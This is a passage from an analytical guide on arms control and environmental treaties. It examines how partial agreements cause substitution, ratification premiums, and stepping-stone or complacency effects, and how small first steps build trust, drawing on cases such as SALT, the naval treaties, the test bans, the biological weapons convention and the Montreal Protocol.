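The participants later disagreed about how much they could have foreseen. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon does not believe that Kissinger had missed those implications. In 1969 the American arms control agency had predicted that 400 Soviet heavy missiles could carry 3,200 warheads by 1978. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, wrote in 1985 that MIRVs were the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up, because many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history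 of the talks. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced both a ban and a sharp limit on missile defences through the Pentagon, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree.

Kissinger defended the agreement itself. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he pointed out that its limits matched the forces the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, he blamed the later problems on the failure to reach a further agreement. Brezhnev had offered a limit of 1,000 missiles with MIRVs in 1974. American officials thought that limit intolerable, and the Soviet Union later exceeded it.

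On this evidence, s was close to zero for the United States and probably small for the Soviet Union, so the agreement caused little of the growth. A stronger complaint is that the agreement left out MIRVs, the weapons that mattered most. The right comparison for that complaint is an agreement that banned MIRVs, if the two sides could have reached one.

The treaty on missile defences, signed the same day, should have made s negative, because it removed one of the original reasons for MIRVs. The United States kept deploying them anyway. By then its planners also wanted them to match the growing number of Soviet missiles and to cover more targets.

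### Cruisers after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better example of real substitution. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers and stopped most new construction of them for ten years. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and a gun calibre of 8 inches, but it did not limit how many cruisers each navy could build.

Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard. Britain and Australia built 13 cruisers of about 10,000 tons and Japan built eight. The US Congress authorised eight in 1924 and another 15 in 1929. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because the American and British governments could not agree on cruiser limits.

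Navies would have built some of these cruisers anyway, because ships from the First World War were wearing out and Britain had long trade routes to protect. But most cruisers built during the war had been much smaller, and it is hard to explain without the treaty why so many navies then chose 10,000 tons.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap by limiting total cruiser tonnage for the three largest navies. It counted cruisers as heavy if their guns were larger than 6.1 inches.

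| Tonnage allowed | Battleships and battlecruisers (1922) | Heavy cruisers (1930) | Light cruisers (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The United States had to settle for 18 of its 23 planned heavy cruisers. Japan then designed the Mogami class, "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and hulls big enough for the 8-inch guns it later installed. The United States responded with large light cruisers of its own. This second round of substitution was more limited because every ship still counted toward a limit on total tonnage. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

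Even with the cruiser race, the 1922 treaty probably lowered the danger. A cruiser could not fight a battleship, so money spent on cruisers probably added less danger than the same money spent on battleships.

### What ratification costs at home

A government may also have to promise new weapons to get a limit approved at home. Kreps and colleagues call this the ratification premium and argue that dovish presidents have to promise more than hawkish ones.

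In their model, a politician's payoff is

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f),

where m is the share of national resources spent on arms, f is the rival's share, and g measures how much the politician cares about getting the better of the rival. Suppose both countries spend 20 percent. A politician with g = 1 would like to spend about 25 percent. One with g = 0.5 would like to spend about 12 percent, even if the rival cuts nothing.

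A dove might therefore sign a treaty knowing that the rival will break it. Most senators cannot judge the treaty, so they look to a colleague who can, often a hawk on a defence committee. That colleague can ask for something in return for an endorsement, usually more spending on weapons the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative after the president agrees, because the hawk would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty and the other senators can see what the president conceded.

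Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Main offer at home | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Nixon | Trident submarine and B-1 bomber | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence budget growth of about 4% a year | Withdrawn |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost nothing | No votes against |
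| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 |

Nixon conceded little with his offer, because the administration, Kissinger later said, was determined to take those steps anyway. Jimmy Carter had planned to increase the defence budget by 3 percent after inflation. Senator Sam Nunn, whose endorsement he needed for the treaty, wanted 4 to 5 percent, and Carter announced about 4 percent on 12 December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on ratification. He had promised the extra spending without getting the treaty, although the invasion would probably have led to higher spending in any case.

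The second pair is the closer match. The Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and New START to 1,550, though New START counted each bomber as only one warhead. Every Republican who voted supported the Moscow Treaty, but only 32 percent supported New START. Barack Obama offered $80 billion for modernisation in May 2010 and added $4.1 billion after Republican gains in that November's elections. Jon Kyl, the senator Obama had mainly courted, still refused to endorse the treaty, and Obama had to find someone else who would.

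Four cases are too few to show how large the premium usually is. Relations with Russia had worsened between the two treaties, and Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary, so only part of the $85 billion was meant to win votes. As with MIRVs, the right comparison is with what the government would have built anyway.

A negotiator can add the premium to the substitution model. If the weapons promised at home add r points of danger, the deal in the first example lowers danger only when 1.5s + r is less than 1. If s is 0.5, the premium must be less than 0.25 points.

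Governments also build weapons to trade them away. In *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, Woolf (2020) doubts that these bargaining chips are as useful as their supporters believe. In 1983 a presidential commission justified the MX missile partly as a way to win cuts in Soviet heavy missiles. Woolf found no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to give it up, and the 1991 strategic arms treaty did not restrain it.

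### Spotting substitution and drafting against it

Several signs suggest that the competition is moving:

- Spending on an unlimited activity rises above what the government had planned before the talks.
- New designs cluster just inside a limit, as cruisers did at 10,000 tons.
- A party tests a system that the draft leaves out.
- The number that the deal limits stays flat while a better measure of the danger keeps rising.
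- Officials insist on conditions for banning a possible substitute that they know the other side will refuse.

The growth in warheads after 1972 fits the fourth sign, but the agreement caused little of it, so none of these signs is proof. Each is still a reason to ask for an explanation before signing or renewing a deal.

The most direct remedy is to limit whatever does the damage. Negotiators in 1972 limited launchers because satellites could count them. By 1991 they had found a way to limit warheads too. That year's strategic arms treaty set a ceiling of 6,000 and counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same assigned number of warheads. Limits on computing power for artificial intelligence raise a similar problem, because developers can make up for them with better algorithms (see "Partial and comprehensive agreements on artificial intelligence").

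It also helps to limit both the total and the most dangerous categories within it. If a deal limits only the total, effort can move into the most dangerous category, while separate limits on each category encourage the parties to invent a new one. A SALT II draft from November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, combined an overall limit with a separate limit on MIRVs, a ban on certain other systems, and an article against circumvention.

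If a substitute is still untested, the parties should try to ban it straight away, since they will be less willing to give it up once it works. If they cannot agree on a ban, they can set a level of y at which either side may reopen the deal.

A government can reduce the premium by involving likely endorsers before it signs, although Kreps and colleagues point out that endorsers can still ask for more afterwards. It can also try to offer concessions that add less danger, such as better monitoring.

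A wider deal takes longer to negotiate. Suppose it would reduce s from 0.5 to 0.2, cutting the danger from 4 percent a year to 2.6 percent, while the narrow deal would cut it only to 3.5 percent. If no full settlement is likely for ten years, holding out for the wider deal is better than settling permanently for the narrow one, provided the wait is less than about six and a half years. Signing the narrow deal now and widening it later would be safer still, unless signing it makes the wider deal much harder to reach.

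## Judge whether a first deal leads to a second

A narrow deal can make a wider one easier or harder to reach. According to the stepping-stone hypothesis, a first deal helps because it builds institutions, gives some people a stake in going further and lets the parties learn how to check on each other. According to the complacency hypothesis, a first deal satisfies the public and removes the pressure that led the parties to negotiate.

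Under the break-even rule, the result depends heavily on whether a first deal slows or speeds further talks. In the earlier example, a deal that halved the danger but nearly stopped the talks raised the chance that disaster comes first from 29 to 50 percent. If it had instead doubled progress to 20 percent a year, that chance would have fallen to 9 percent.

Much of the recent case for partial agreements as stepping stones comes from climate policy. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, cited nuclear arms control to argue that smaller measures could lead to bigger ones where all-or-nothing UN climate talks had stalled. In a paper for the Stanley Center, Charles Sabel and David Victor recommended breaking the climate problem into smaller units that small groups of countries could work on, with diplomats combining the results later. Some people who worked on nuclear arms control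 were less impressed by its record. In 1975 the physicist Bernard Feld allowed that the 1963 test ban may have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster" (quoted in Boyer 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*).

### A model of small wins

Urpelainen (2013), in *A model of dynamic climate governance*, assumes that present politics rule out an immediate solution to global warming. Governments should therefore choose "small wins" that are feasible now with the "big dream" of a comprehensive regime in mind. On this view, an early measure is valuable mainly for the technology and political support it creates for later ones.

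Suppose a government keeps cutting a dangerous activity until the burden of cutting one more percentage point would outweigh its political value. Let v be the political value of each point, which depends on public pressure, and let the burden of the next point be c × x, where x is the size of the cut so far. The government stops at x = v/c. To use invented numbers, if v is 30 and c is 1, it will agree to a 30 percent cut and refuse anything deeper.

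The first deal can change both numbers. If firms learn to do without the activity and c falls by a third, the government will accept a 45 percent cut next time. If the deal also lowers public pressure by a third, the government will stay at 30 percent. Writing v′ and c′ for the values after the deal, the next deal goes further when

v′/v > c′/c.

For a first deal to lead to a second, it must reduce the cost of further cuts by a larger proportion than it reduces the pressure for them. Both hypotheses can be true of the same deal. The table assumes that each deal in a series has the same effect.

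| Effect of each deal | First limit | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls by a third, pressure holds | 30% | 45% | 68% | 100% | – |
| Cost falls by a third, pressure falls by a tenth | 30% | 41% | 55% | 74% | 100% |
| Cost and pressure both fall by a third | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The model also shows why the largest available first cut may be the wrong one. Suppose the government could either cut 30 percent with existing methods, which would leave c unchanged, or cut 20 percent in a way that forces firms to develop a substitute, which would halve c. If pressure holds, the larger cut leads to no further cuts, while the smaller one leads to a 60 percent cut in the next round. Over two rounds, the smaller first cut is better at any discount factor above one-third.

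Hale (2018) argues in *Catalytic cooperation* that if early emissions cuts make later ones cheaper for everyone, a country that moves first gives the others a reason to follow, and punishing laggards matters less. This challenges climate negotiators' usual view that the main problem is free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' cuts without making its own.

### Easy cases get first deals

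Governments sign first deals mostly where agreement is easy, so comparing how often disputes with and without a first deal reach a full settlement would be misleading.

Suppose there are 50 easy disputes and 50 hard ones. The parties eventually settle 60 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, whether or not they sign a first deal. They sign first deals in 40 of the easy disputes and 10 of the hard ones. They then settle 25 of the 50 disputes with a first deal and 10 of the 50 without one. First deals seem to raise the chance of a settlement from 20 to 50 percent, although they have no effect.

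The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Governments sometimes accept a partial deal because talks on a full one have just failed. A long wait for the second deal may then reflect only how hard the problem was.

Looking at the two quantities in the model is more informative. If the stepping-stone hypothesis is right, the next step should become easier after a first deal, and because of that deal. If the complacency hypothesis is right, pressure should fall after the deal by more than other events can explain. The three sequences below allow this comparison, though three cases cannot show how often either effect occurs.

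### Nuclear tests

In October 1958, the American, British and Soviet governments began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and they stopped testing while they talked. The obstacle was underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The American government wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies.

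The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how many inspections to allow annually. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union three. In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer. It proposed a similar number again in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding described in the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean, in conversations without an interpreter, had offered to accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

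The two sides were only four or five inspections apart, but compromise was hard because Soviet leaders saw any inspection as a security risk and President John F. Kennedy had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Senate. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, then offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water "as a first step towards the comprehensive agreement", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, and the negotiators finished within two weeks.

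The Limited Test Ban Treaty could have come earlier. Kimball and Boese note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961. The Soviet government, which had just resumed testing, said it would accept only a comprehensive ban. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

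The Limited Test Ban Treaty let its parties keep testing underground as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond their own borders. The table compares the five years before 1963 with the five years after, using the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| | Tests, 1958–62 | Tests, 1964–68 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 172 | 75 |
| All countries | 368 | 337 |

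The main powers did not test for almost three years of the earlier period, which lowers its figures in the comparison. Even so, American testing rose while Soviet testing fell by more than half. Over the longer run, countries carried out 550 tests up to the end of 1962 and 1,446 from 1964 to 1996. The American, British and Soviet governments stopped testing above ground, and France and China only ever carried out 73 atmospheric tests between them. About 95 percent of the later tests were therefore underground.

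The treaty reduced fallout, which was what its supporters most wanted. It did little to slow weapons development, and it may have made a full ban harder to get. Kimball and Boese explain that Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. These promises were a ratification premium, as described in the previous section. They strengthened the institutions with most to lose from a full ban, although a first deal is supposed to create supporters for the next one.

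Public pressure also declined. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. Boyer found that the number of magazine articles on nuclear weapons fell steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union's convention had attracted hundreds a few years earlier, but only 25 delegates came in 1964, and the organisation disbanded.

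The treaty was one of several causes. Boyer attributes much of the decline to the appearance of progress and to the disappearance of the tests from view, and the treaty helped to bring about both. But the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had also passed, relations with the Soviet Union were improving, and enthusiasm for nuclear power was growing. These causes can't be separated using the polls, because the crisis and the treaty both happened between them. Evidence from other countries suggests a slower decline. According to *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013), about 200,000 people joined antinuclear Easter marches in 1962 and half a million in 1964, the year after the treaty. The movement then nearly vanished from politics in the late 1960s. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, the historian Lawrence Wittner also blames exhaustion among activists.

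Complacency cannot explain the whole delay, because governments came closest to a full ban when the public was paying little attention. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the American and Soviet governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but that it then stalled in the Senate over accusations of Soviet cheating. In talks between 1977 and 1980, the American, British and Soviet governments agreed in principle on a full ban with on-site inspections, the issue that had prevented one in 1963. A chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) shows that they still disagreed about verification details and what would happen after the treaty's first three years. The talks lapsed, and the Reagan administration did not resume them. The freeze campaign then brought nuclear weapons back to the centre of American politics, but it did not produce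 a test ban.

According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, six countries tried to turn the 1963 treaty into a comprehensive ban in August 1988 by proposing an amendment to extend it to all environments. Any amendment needed the approval of all three original parties, including the United States, which opposed this one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, followed in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. Its preamble recalls the 1963 treaty's aim of ending all tests "for all time", but the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than the earlier treaty. The Soviet government stopped testing in 1990 and the American government in 1992. In 1995 the nuclear powers also promised a test ban by 1996 as part of a deal to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

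The 1996 treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and nine are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in mid-2026 brought total ratifications to 179.

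Governments have mostly observed the ban anyway. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea. But late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start tests "on an equal basis". Russia said it would test only if the United States did first. Inspectors could check such accusations if the treaty were in force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) urges the nuclear powers to adopt voluntary measures as a substitute. One proposal, from an American official in 2023, would let American, Russian and Chinese observers bring radiation detectors to each other's experiments to confirm that none set off a chain reaction.

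### Biological and chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep them. In the late 1960s, governments at the disarmament talks in Geneva were considering whether to ban possession of both. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first.

Most military planners thought biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use, so they would lose little from a ban. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Chemical weapons, by contrast, had long been used in war, and the United States and the Soviet Union held large stocks of them. Governments also thought a ban on chemical weapons would require inspecting chemical factories.

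The Soviet Union, its allies and several non-aligned countries objected to the split. They argued that it would weaken the Geneva Protocol, which treated the two kinds of weapons together, and that a ban on biological weapons would make a chemical ban less urgent. This second argument was the complacency hypothesis applied to governments as well as the public. The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In Article IX, the parties responded to the objectors by promising to continue negotiating in good faith towards "early agreement" on chemical weapons.

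The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. Article IX of the earlier treaty, which promised further negotiations on chemical weapons, kept the subject on the agenda but set no deadline and no penalty for delay. Other events did more to bring about an agreement. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections at short notice. As the Cold War ended, the American and Soviet governments also had less reason to keep their stocks.

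The chemical convention has its own inspectorate, in The Hague, and by July 2023 the parties had destroyed all their declared stocks. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, despite the inspections. The biological convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

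Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other governments no right to inspect the site. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992.

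Governments began negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of companies and of American biodefence work. In 2022 the parties set up a working group that could consider verification again. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI system. By 2026, 54 years after the signing, the convention still had no inspection system.

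The early deal caused trouble, as the objectors expected, but it did not prevent a chemical ban. Instead, it left biological weapons with a weaker ban than chemical weapons, because the governments that wanted inspectors had already agreed to it and had little left to trade. If negotiators had handled the two bans together, they might have won inspections for both in 1993.

Whether that would have been worth the wait depends on what the early ban achieved in the meantime. It may have achieved little for the two largest powers, because the United States had already given up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union cheated. It is harder to know how many other governments would have started programmes if possession had remained legal.

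### The ozone layer

Refrigerators, spray cans and foam once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 scientists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Public concern then faded, officials shelved plans to regulate other uses, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped work on substitutes. World production began to rise again in the early 1980s. So far, the ozone case fits the complacency hypothesis.

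The next step was an international agreement, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which required no cuts but committed governments to share research and prepared the way for negotiations on limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which called for the first international cuts, and they quickly tightened it.

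| Year and place | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| 1985, Vienna | Research and exchange of data, no limits |
| 1987, Montreal | Industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about 1999 |
| 1990, London | Industrial countries to end that use by 2000, with a fund for developing countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Industrial countries to end it by 1996, with limits on more chemicals |
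| 2016, Kigali | Cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Every UN member has now joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol covers.

Substitutes were the most important reason for this growth. The cuts agreed in 1987 guaranteed a market for alternatives, which gave firms a reason to develop them. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A producer with a substitute to sell could also gain from a stricter treaty, because a ban would remove competition from cheaper CFCs. Some electronics manufacturers found that they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without CFCs. In the model's terms, c fell, partly because of the deal.

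Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. Staying out became more expensive as more countries joined, so the protocol could start with a small group (see "Settle who must join, how long the deal lasts and how it ends"). Developing countries got ten more years to meet the limits and, from 1990, help with the cost.

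The Montreal Protocol kept up the scientific pressure by requiring expert panels to review the evidence and the available technology at least every four years. If the panels showed that deeper cuts were necessary, the parties could vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without sending a new treaty to every parliament. Test-ban negotiators had no similar process, so every step beyond the 1963 treaty needed a new agreement and another fight in the Senate.

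The protocol does not deserve all the credit. The ozone hole was frightening, and scientists found it independently of the Vienna negotiations. By early 1988 researchers had strong evidence that CFCs were the cause, which would have raised demand for cuts whatever governments had signed. The problem was also easier than most because a few firms made most of the world's CFCs and no government thought its survival depended on the chemicals.

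The comparison with 1978 partly answers that objection, because the chemicals and the leading firms were the same. The spray-can ban covered the most visible use and set no timetable for the rest, so DuPont had no market to prepare for. The protocol set dates for cuts in all the main uses. New evidence still explains some of the difference, though no one can say how much.

### Does progress need a crisis?

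*Achieving the Vision of the NPT* (2011) applies this question to nuclear abolition and concludes that small steps probably cannot achieve it without "signal events", large shocks that push governments past their usual limits. Part of its argument comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains.

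Suppose a disarmament step has an even chance of making a country 30 points more secure or 20 points less secure. On average the country gains 5 points. A leader who counts losses double values the step at half of 30 minus half of 40, or −5, and refuses it.

Now suppose a nuclear crisis convinces the leader that the country is already 30 points below an acceptable level of security. Doing nothing means a certain loss of 30, which counts as 60. The same step now leads either to no loss or to a loss of 50, which counts as 100. The step therefore counts as an average loss of 50, which is less than 60, so the leader agrees. The crisis has changed the decision even though the step would have the same effects as before.

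The record gives this argument some support. Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about renewing arms control efforts in the last days of the Cuban missile crisis, and their governments signed the test ban nine months later. The Montreal Protocol came after the discovery of the ozone hole, and the Chemical Weapons Convention after Iraq's gas attacks.

A crisis, however, helps only if negotiators have a draft ready to sign. In Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet side accepted a text that the American and British governments had drafted the previous August, with two changes. The negotiators agreed on both in a single trade, dropping a clause on peaceful explosions in return for one on withdrawal. Where governments were unprepared or unwilling, shocks achieved little. Neither the Sverdlovsk leak nor the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in late 2001 brought inspections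 of biological laboratories. The American government had rejected the draft inspection system a few months before the letters.

The two views are compatible if progress depends on both how often shocks occur and how ready governments are to use them. Suppose a large enough shock has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. If earlier agreements have left behind draft texts, monitoring stations and experienced officials, perhaps half of these shocks would lead to a full settlement, or 2.5 percent a year. If nobody has prepared, perhaps one in ten would lead to one, or 0.5 percent a year. A first deal could then be valuable even if nothing visible followed for decades.

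First deals can also provoke their opponents. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, points out that SALT and the 1972 treaty on missile defences stimulated a backlash from American critics instead of building momentum for larger cuts. The critics claimed that the Soviet Union was using arms control to "lull" the West while it gained superiority. They came to power with Reagan's election in 1980. Gallagher blames arms control experts for treating politics as outside their subject. In the early 1950s a State Department panel chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had recommended limited agreements and a long effort to persuade Americans and their allies that nuclear superiority could not keep them safe. Later experts worked much harder on the technical side of that advice than on the persuasion.

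### When each hypothesis held

The table puts the sequences in the model's terms. The biological convention appears twice because governments needed two different things after it.

| First deal | Cost of the next step | Pressure for the next step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Rose as laboratories expanded underground testing | Fell, especially in the United States | A full ban after 33 years, still not in force |
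| Biological convention, 1972, as a step to a chemical ban | Changed little until the Cold War ended | Rose after Iraq's attacks | A chemical ban after 21 years |
| Biological convention, 1972, as a step to inspections | Rose as the biotechnology industry grew | Stayed low outside a small group of governments and experts | No inspections after 54 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Fell as firms developed substitutes | Rose with new evidence | A full phase-out of CFCs agreed after 3 years |

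The stepping-stone hypothesis held where the first deal made the next step easier for the people who would have to take it. Fixed dates for cuts and a standing procedure for tightening them helped, because firms could plan for stricter limits and new evidence led quickly to a decision. A general promise to keep talking, like the one in Article IX, had much less effect.

Complacency set in when the first deal removed the visible harm but left the activity that governments or firms valued. For example, weapons development continued after fallout disappeared, and refrigerators still used CFCs after spray cans stopped using them. Complacency was more likely when leaders had won support for the deal by promising more of what it still allowed.

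A negotiator can check for these conditions before signing. If no firm, agency or government will gain more from a second deal once the first is in force, the negotiator has little reason to set a, the rate of progress under the deal, above b. The deal may still pass the break-even rule, but only because of the danger it removes by itself.

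## Choose the size of the first step and the inspections it needs

A government that does not trust its partner can start with a small step, so that it loses little if the partner cheats. It can also ask for inspections to detect cheating early. But small steps take time, and a partner willing to wait can comply with them and cheat later. Inspections may also show the inspecting side where to attack.

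### Why a small first step can save a large deal

Suppose a government thinks its partner is reliable with probability 0.6. The deal is worth 1 point to the government if the partner keeps it and −2 if the partner cheats. If the deal is carried out all at once, its expected value is (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 2) = −0.2, so the government refuses, even though it thinks the partner is probably reliable.

Now suppose the two sides carry out a tenth of the deal first, and the other nine-tenths only if both have kept the first part. The government still gains 1 point in total if its partner is reliable, but it loses 0.2 points instead of 2 if the partner cheats on the first step. The deal is now worth 0.6 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.52, so the government accepts.

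The small step is worth taking because of what the government learns from it. Its odds are the same as those of the full deal, and on its own it would lose the government 0.02 points on average. In this example, the first step could be as large as three-quarters of the deal and still be worth trying. If the partner were reliable with a probability of only 0.2, the limit would be one-eighth.

The analysis so far assumes that a cheat breaks the deal at the first opportunity. A patient cheat would comply with the first step and cheat on the second. The government would then gain 0.1 points from the first step and lose 1.8 on the second, a net loss of 1.7. That makes the deal worth 0.6 − (0.4 × 1.7) = −0.08, so the government should again refuse it.

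### How fast the stakes can grow

A cheat will show itself early only if waiting does not pay, so the stakes have to grow slowly. Suppose the deal brings each side a yearly benefit in proportion to its size. A partner that cheats gets x times that year's benefit, once, and then the deal ends. If the deal grows by a factor g each year, cheating now is better than waiting a year when

g < (x − 1)/(δx).

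The table shows how long a deal would take to grow from a tenth of its full size to full size. It assumes that a party would gain twice as much by cheating as by keeping a deal of constant size forever.

| Cheat's yearly discount factor | Fastest safe growth per year | Years to reach full size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 6% | 43 |

Small steps therefore work well against a government that needs results before the next election and badly against one that can wait for decades.

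Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a partnership in which each side is unsure whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly set the schedule of stakes, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explain that, in this paper and a 2002 successor, two trustworthy partners can always build lasting cooperation if they start small enough, however likely betrayal seemed at the start.

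Sticking to the schedule is difficult. After a few good years, both sides may want to move straight to the full deal, and a side that expects this and plans to cheat will wait until then. Watson therefore looked for schedules that the partners would not want to renegotiate, and found that only one met a strong version of this requirement. That schedule starts small. In Hua and Watson's later model, one side sets the size of each step and can change its plan at any time, while the other's gain from cheating can take any value in a range. The stakes still start small and rise gradually to the maximum.

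The patient cheat is not a problem when the doubt is about a partner's ability. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied firms that give a new supplier in a developing country a trial order before a large one. A supplier that can't do the work can't hide this by waiting. Similarly, a small first agreement can quickly show whether a monitoring system works, even if it gives little evidence of the other government's intentions.

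### Schelling's case for dividing a bargain

Steps can also give ordinary partners a reason to stay honest. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep its money. If they split the sum into a hundred payments of $10,000, neither ever has to risk more than that, and a party that cheats early loses the rest of the bargain. The six powers used the same method in their 2013 interim deal with Iran, which released Iran's oil revenue in instalments as it complied.

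A series of steps works better if the parties don't know which one will be the last. A known last step is the weak point because nothing comes after it. A party that expects the other to skip the last step has a reason to skip the one before, and so on back to the start. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) note in *Building trust* that when everyone knows which round is the last, partners generally can't build a relationship gradually, because the future is worth less every round.

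Schelling also recommended small bargains as "practice". Two adversaries may not trust each other enough to settle a major issue, but a few minor agreements let each show that it understands the value of a good reputation. They also make it easier to propose something larger, because a government that makes the first offer without a history of agreements may look desperate. Schelling therefore suggested that adversaries hoping for a large settlement keep some minor issues open, so that they always have something to discuss besides the hardest question.

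He applied the same reasoning to penalties. A recipient may not believe a donor that threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds, because carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. A small cut for each small misuse is more credible, and after the donor has made one or two cuts the recipient will expect more cuts. If the only penalty is a large one, the other side can cheat in amounts too small to set it off. The snapback in the 2015 Iran agreement had this drawback because it restored the UN sanctions all at once.

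### When a first step is too small

A concession that gives up nothing doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this point in a 2000 model of costly reassurance, in which a state shows that it is trustworthy by making a sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make.

For example, suppose a peaceful state loses 1 point by scrapping some tanks, while a state planning an attack loses 5. Being trusted is worth 3 points to the peaceful state and 4 to the aggressor, which could exploit it. Only the peaceful state will scrap the tanks, so doing so convinces its rival that it is peaceful. If the concession is half as large, an aggressor loses only 2.5 points and would make it too, so the rival learns nothing. If the concession is more than three times as large as the original, even the peaceful state will refuse.

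Kydd used the end of the Cold War as his main case. Gorbachev accepted the lopsided missile treaty of 1987 and announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for a deal. A government planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have done either. A leader who badly needed to cut military spending might have made the same concessions, but that leader would not have been planning an invasion either.

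Kydd's argument need not conflict with the case for starting small, because the two concern different quantities. A government wants a first step in which it risks little but the other side gives up something a cheat would want to keep. If two hostile governments each scrap a few weapons they were about to retire, they take almost no risk but also learn almost nothing about each other.

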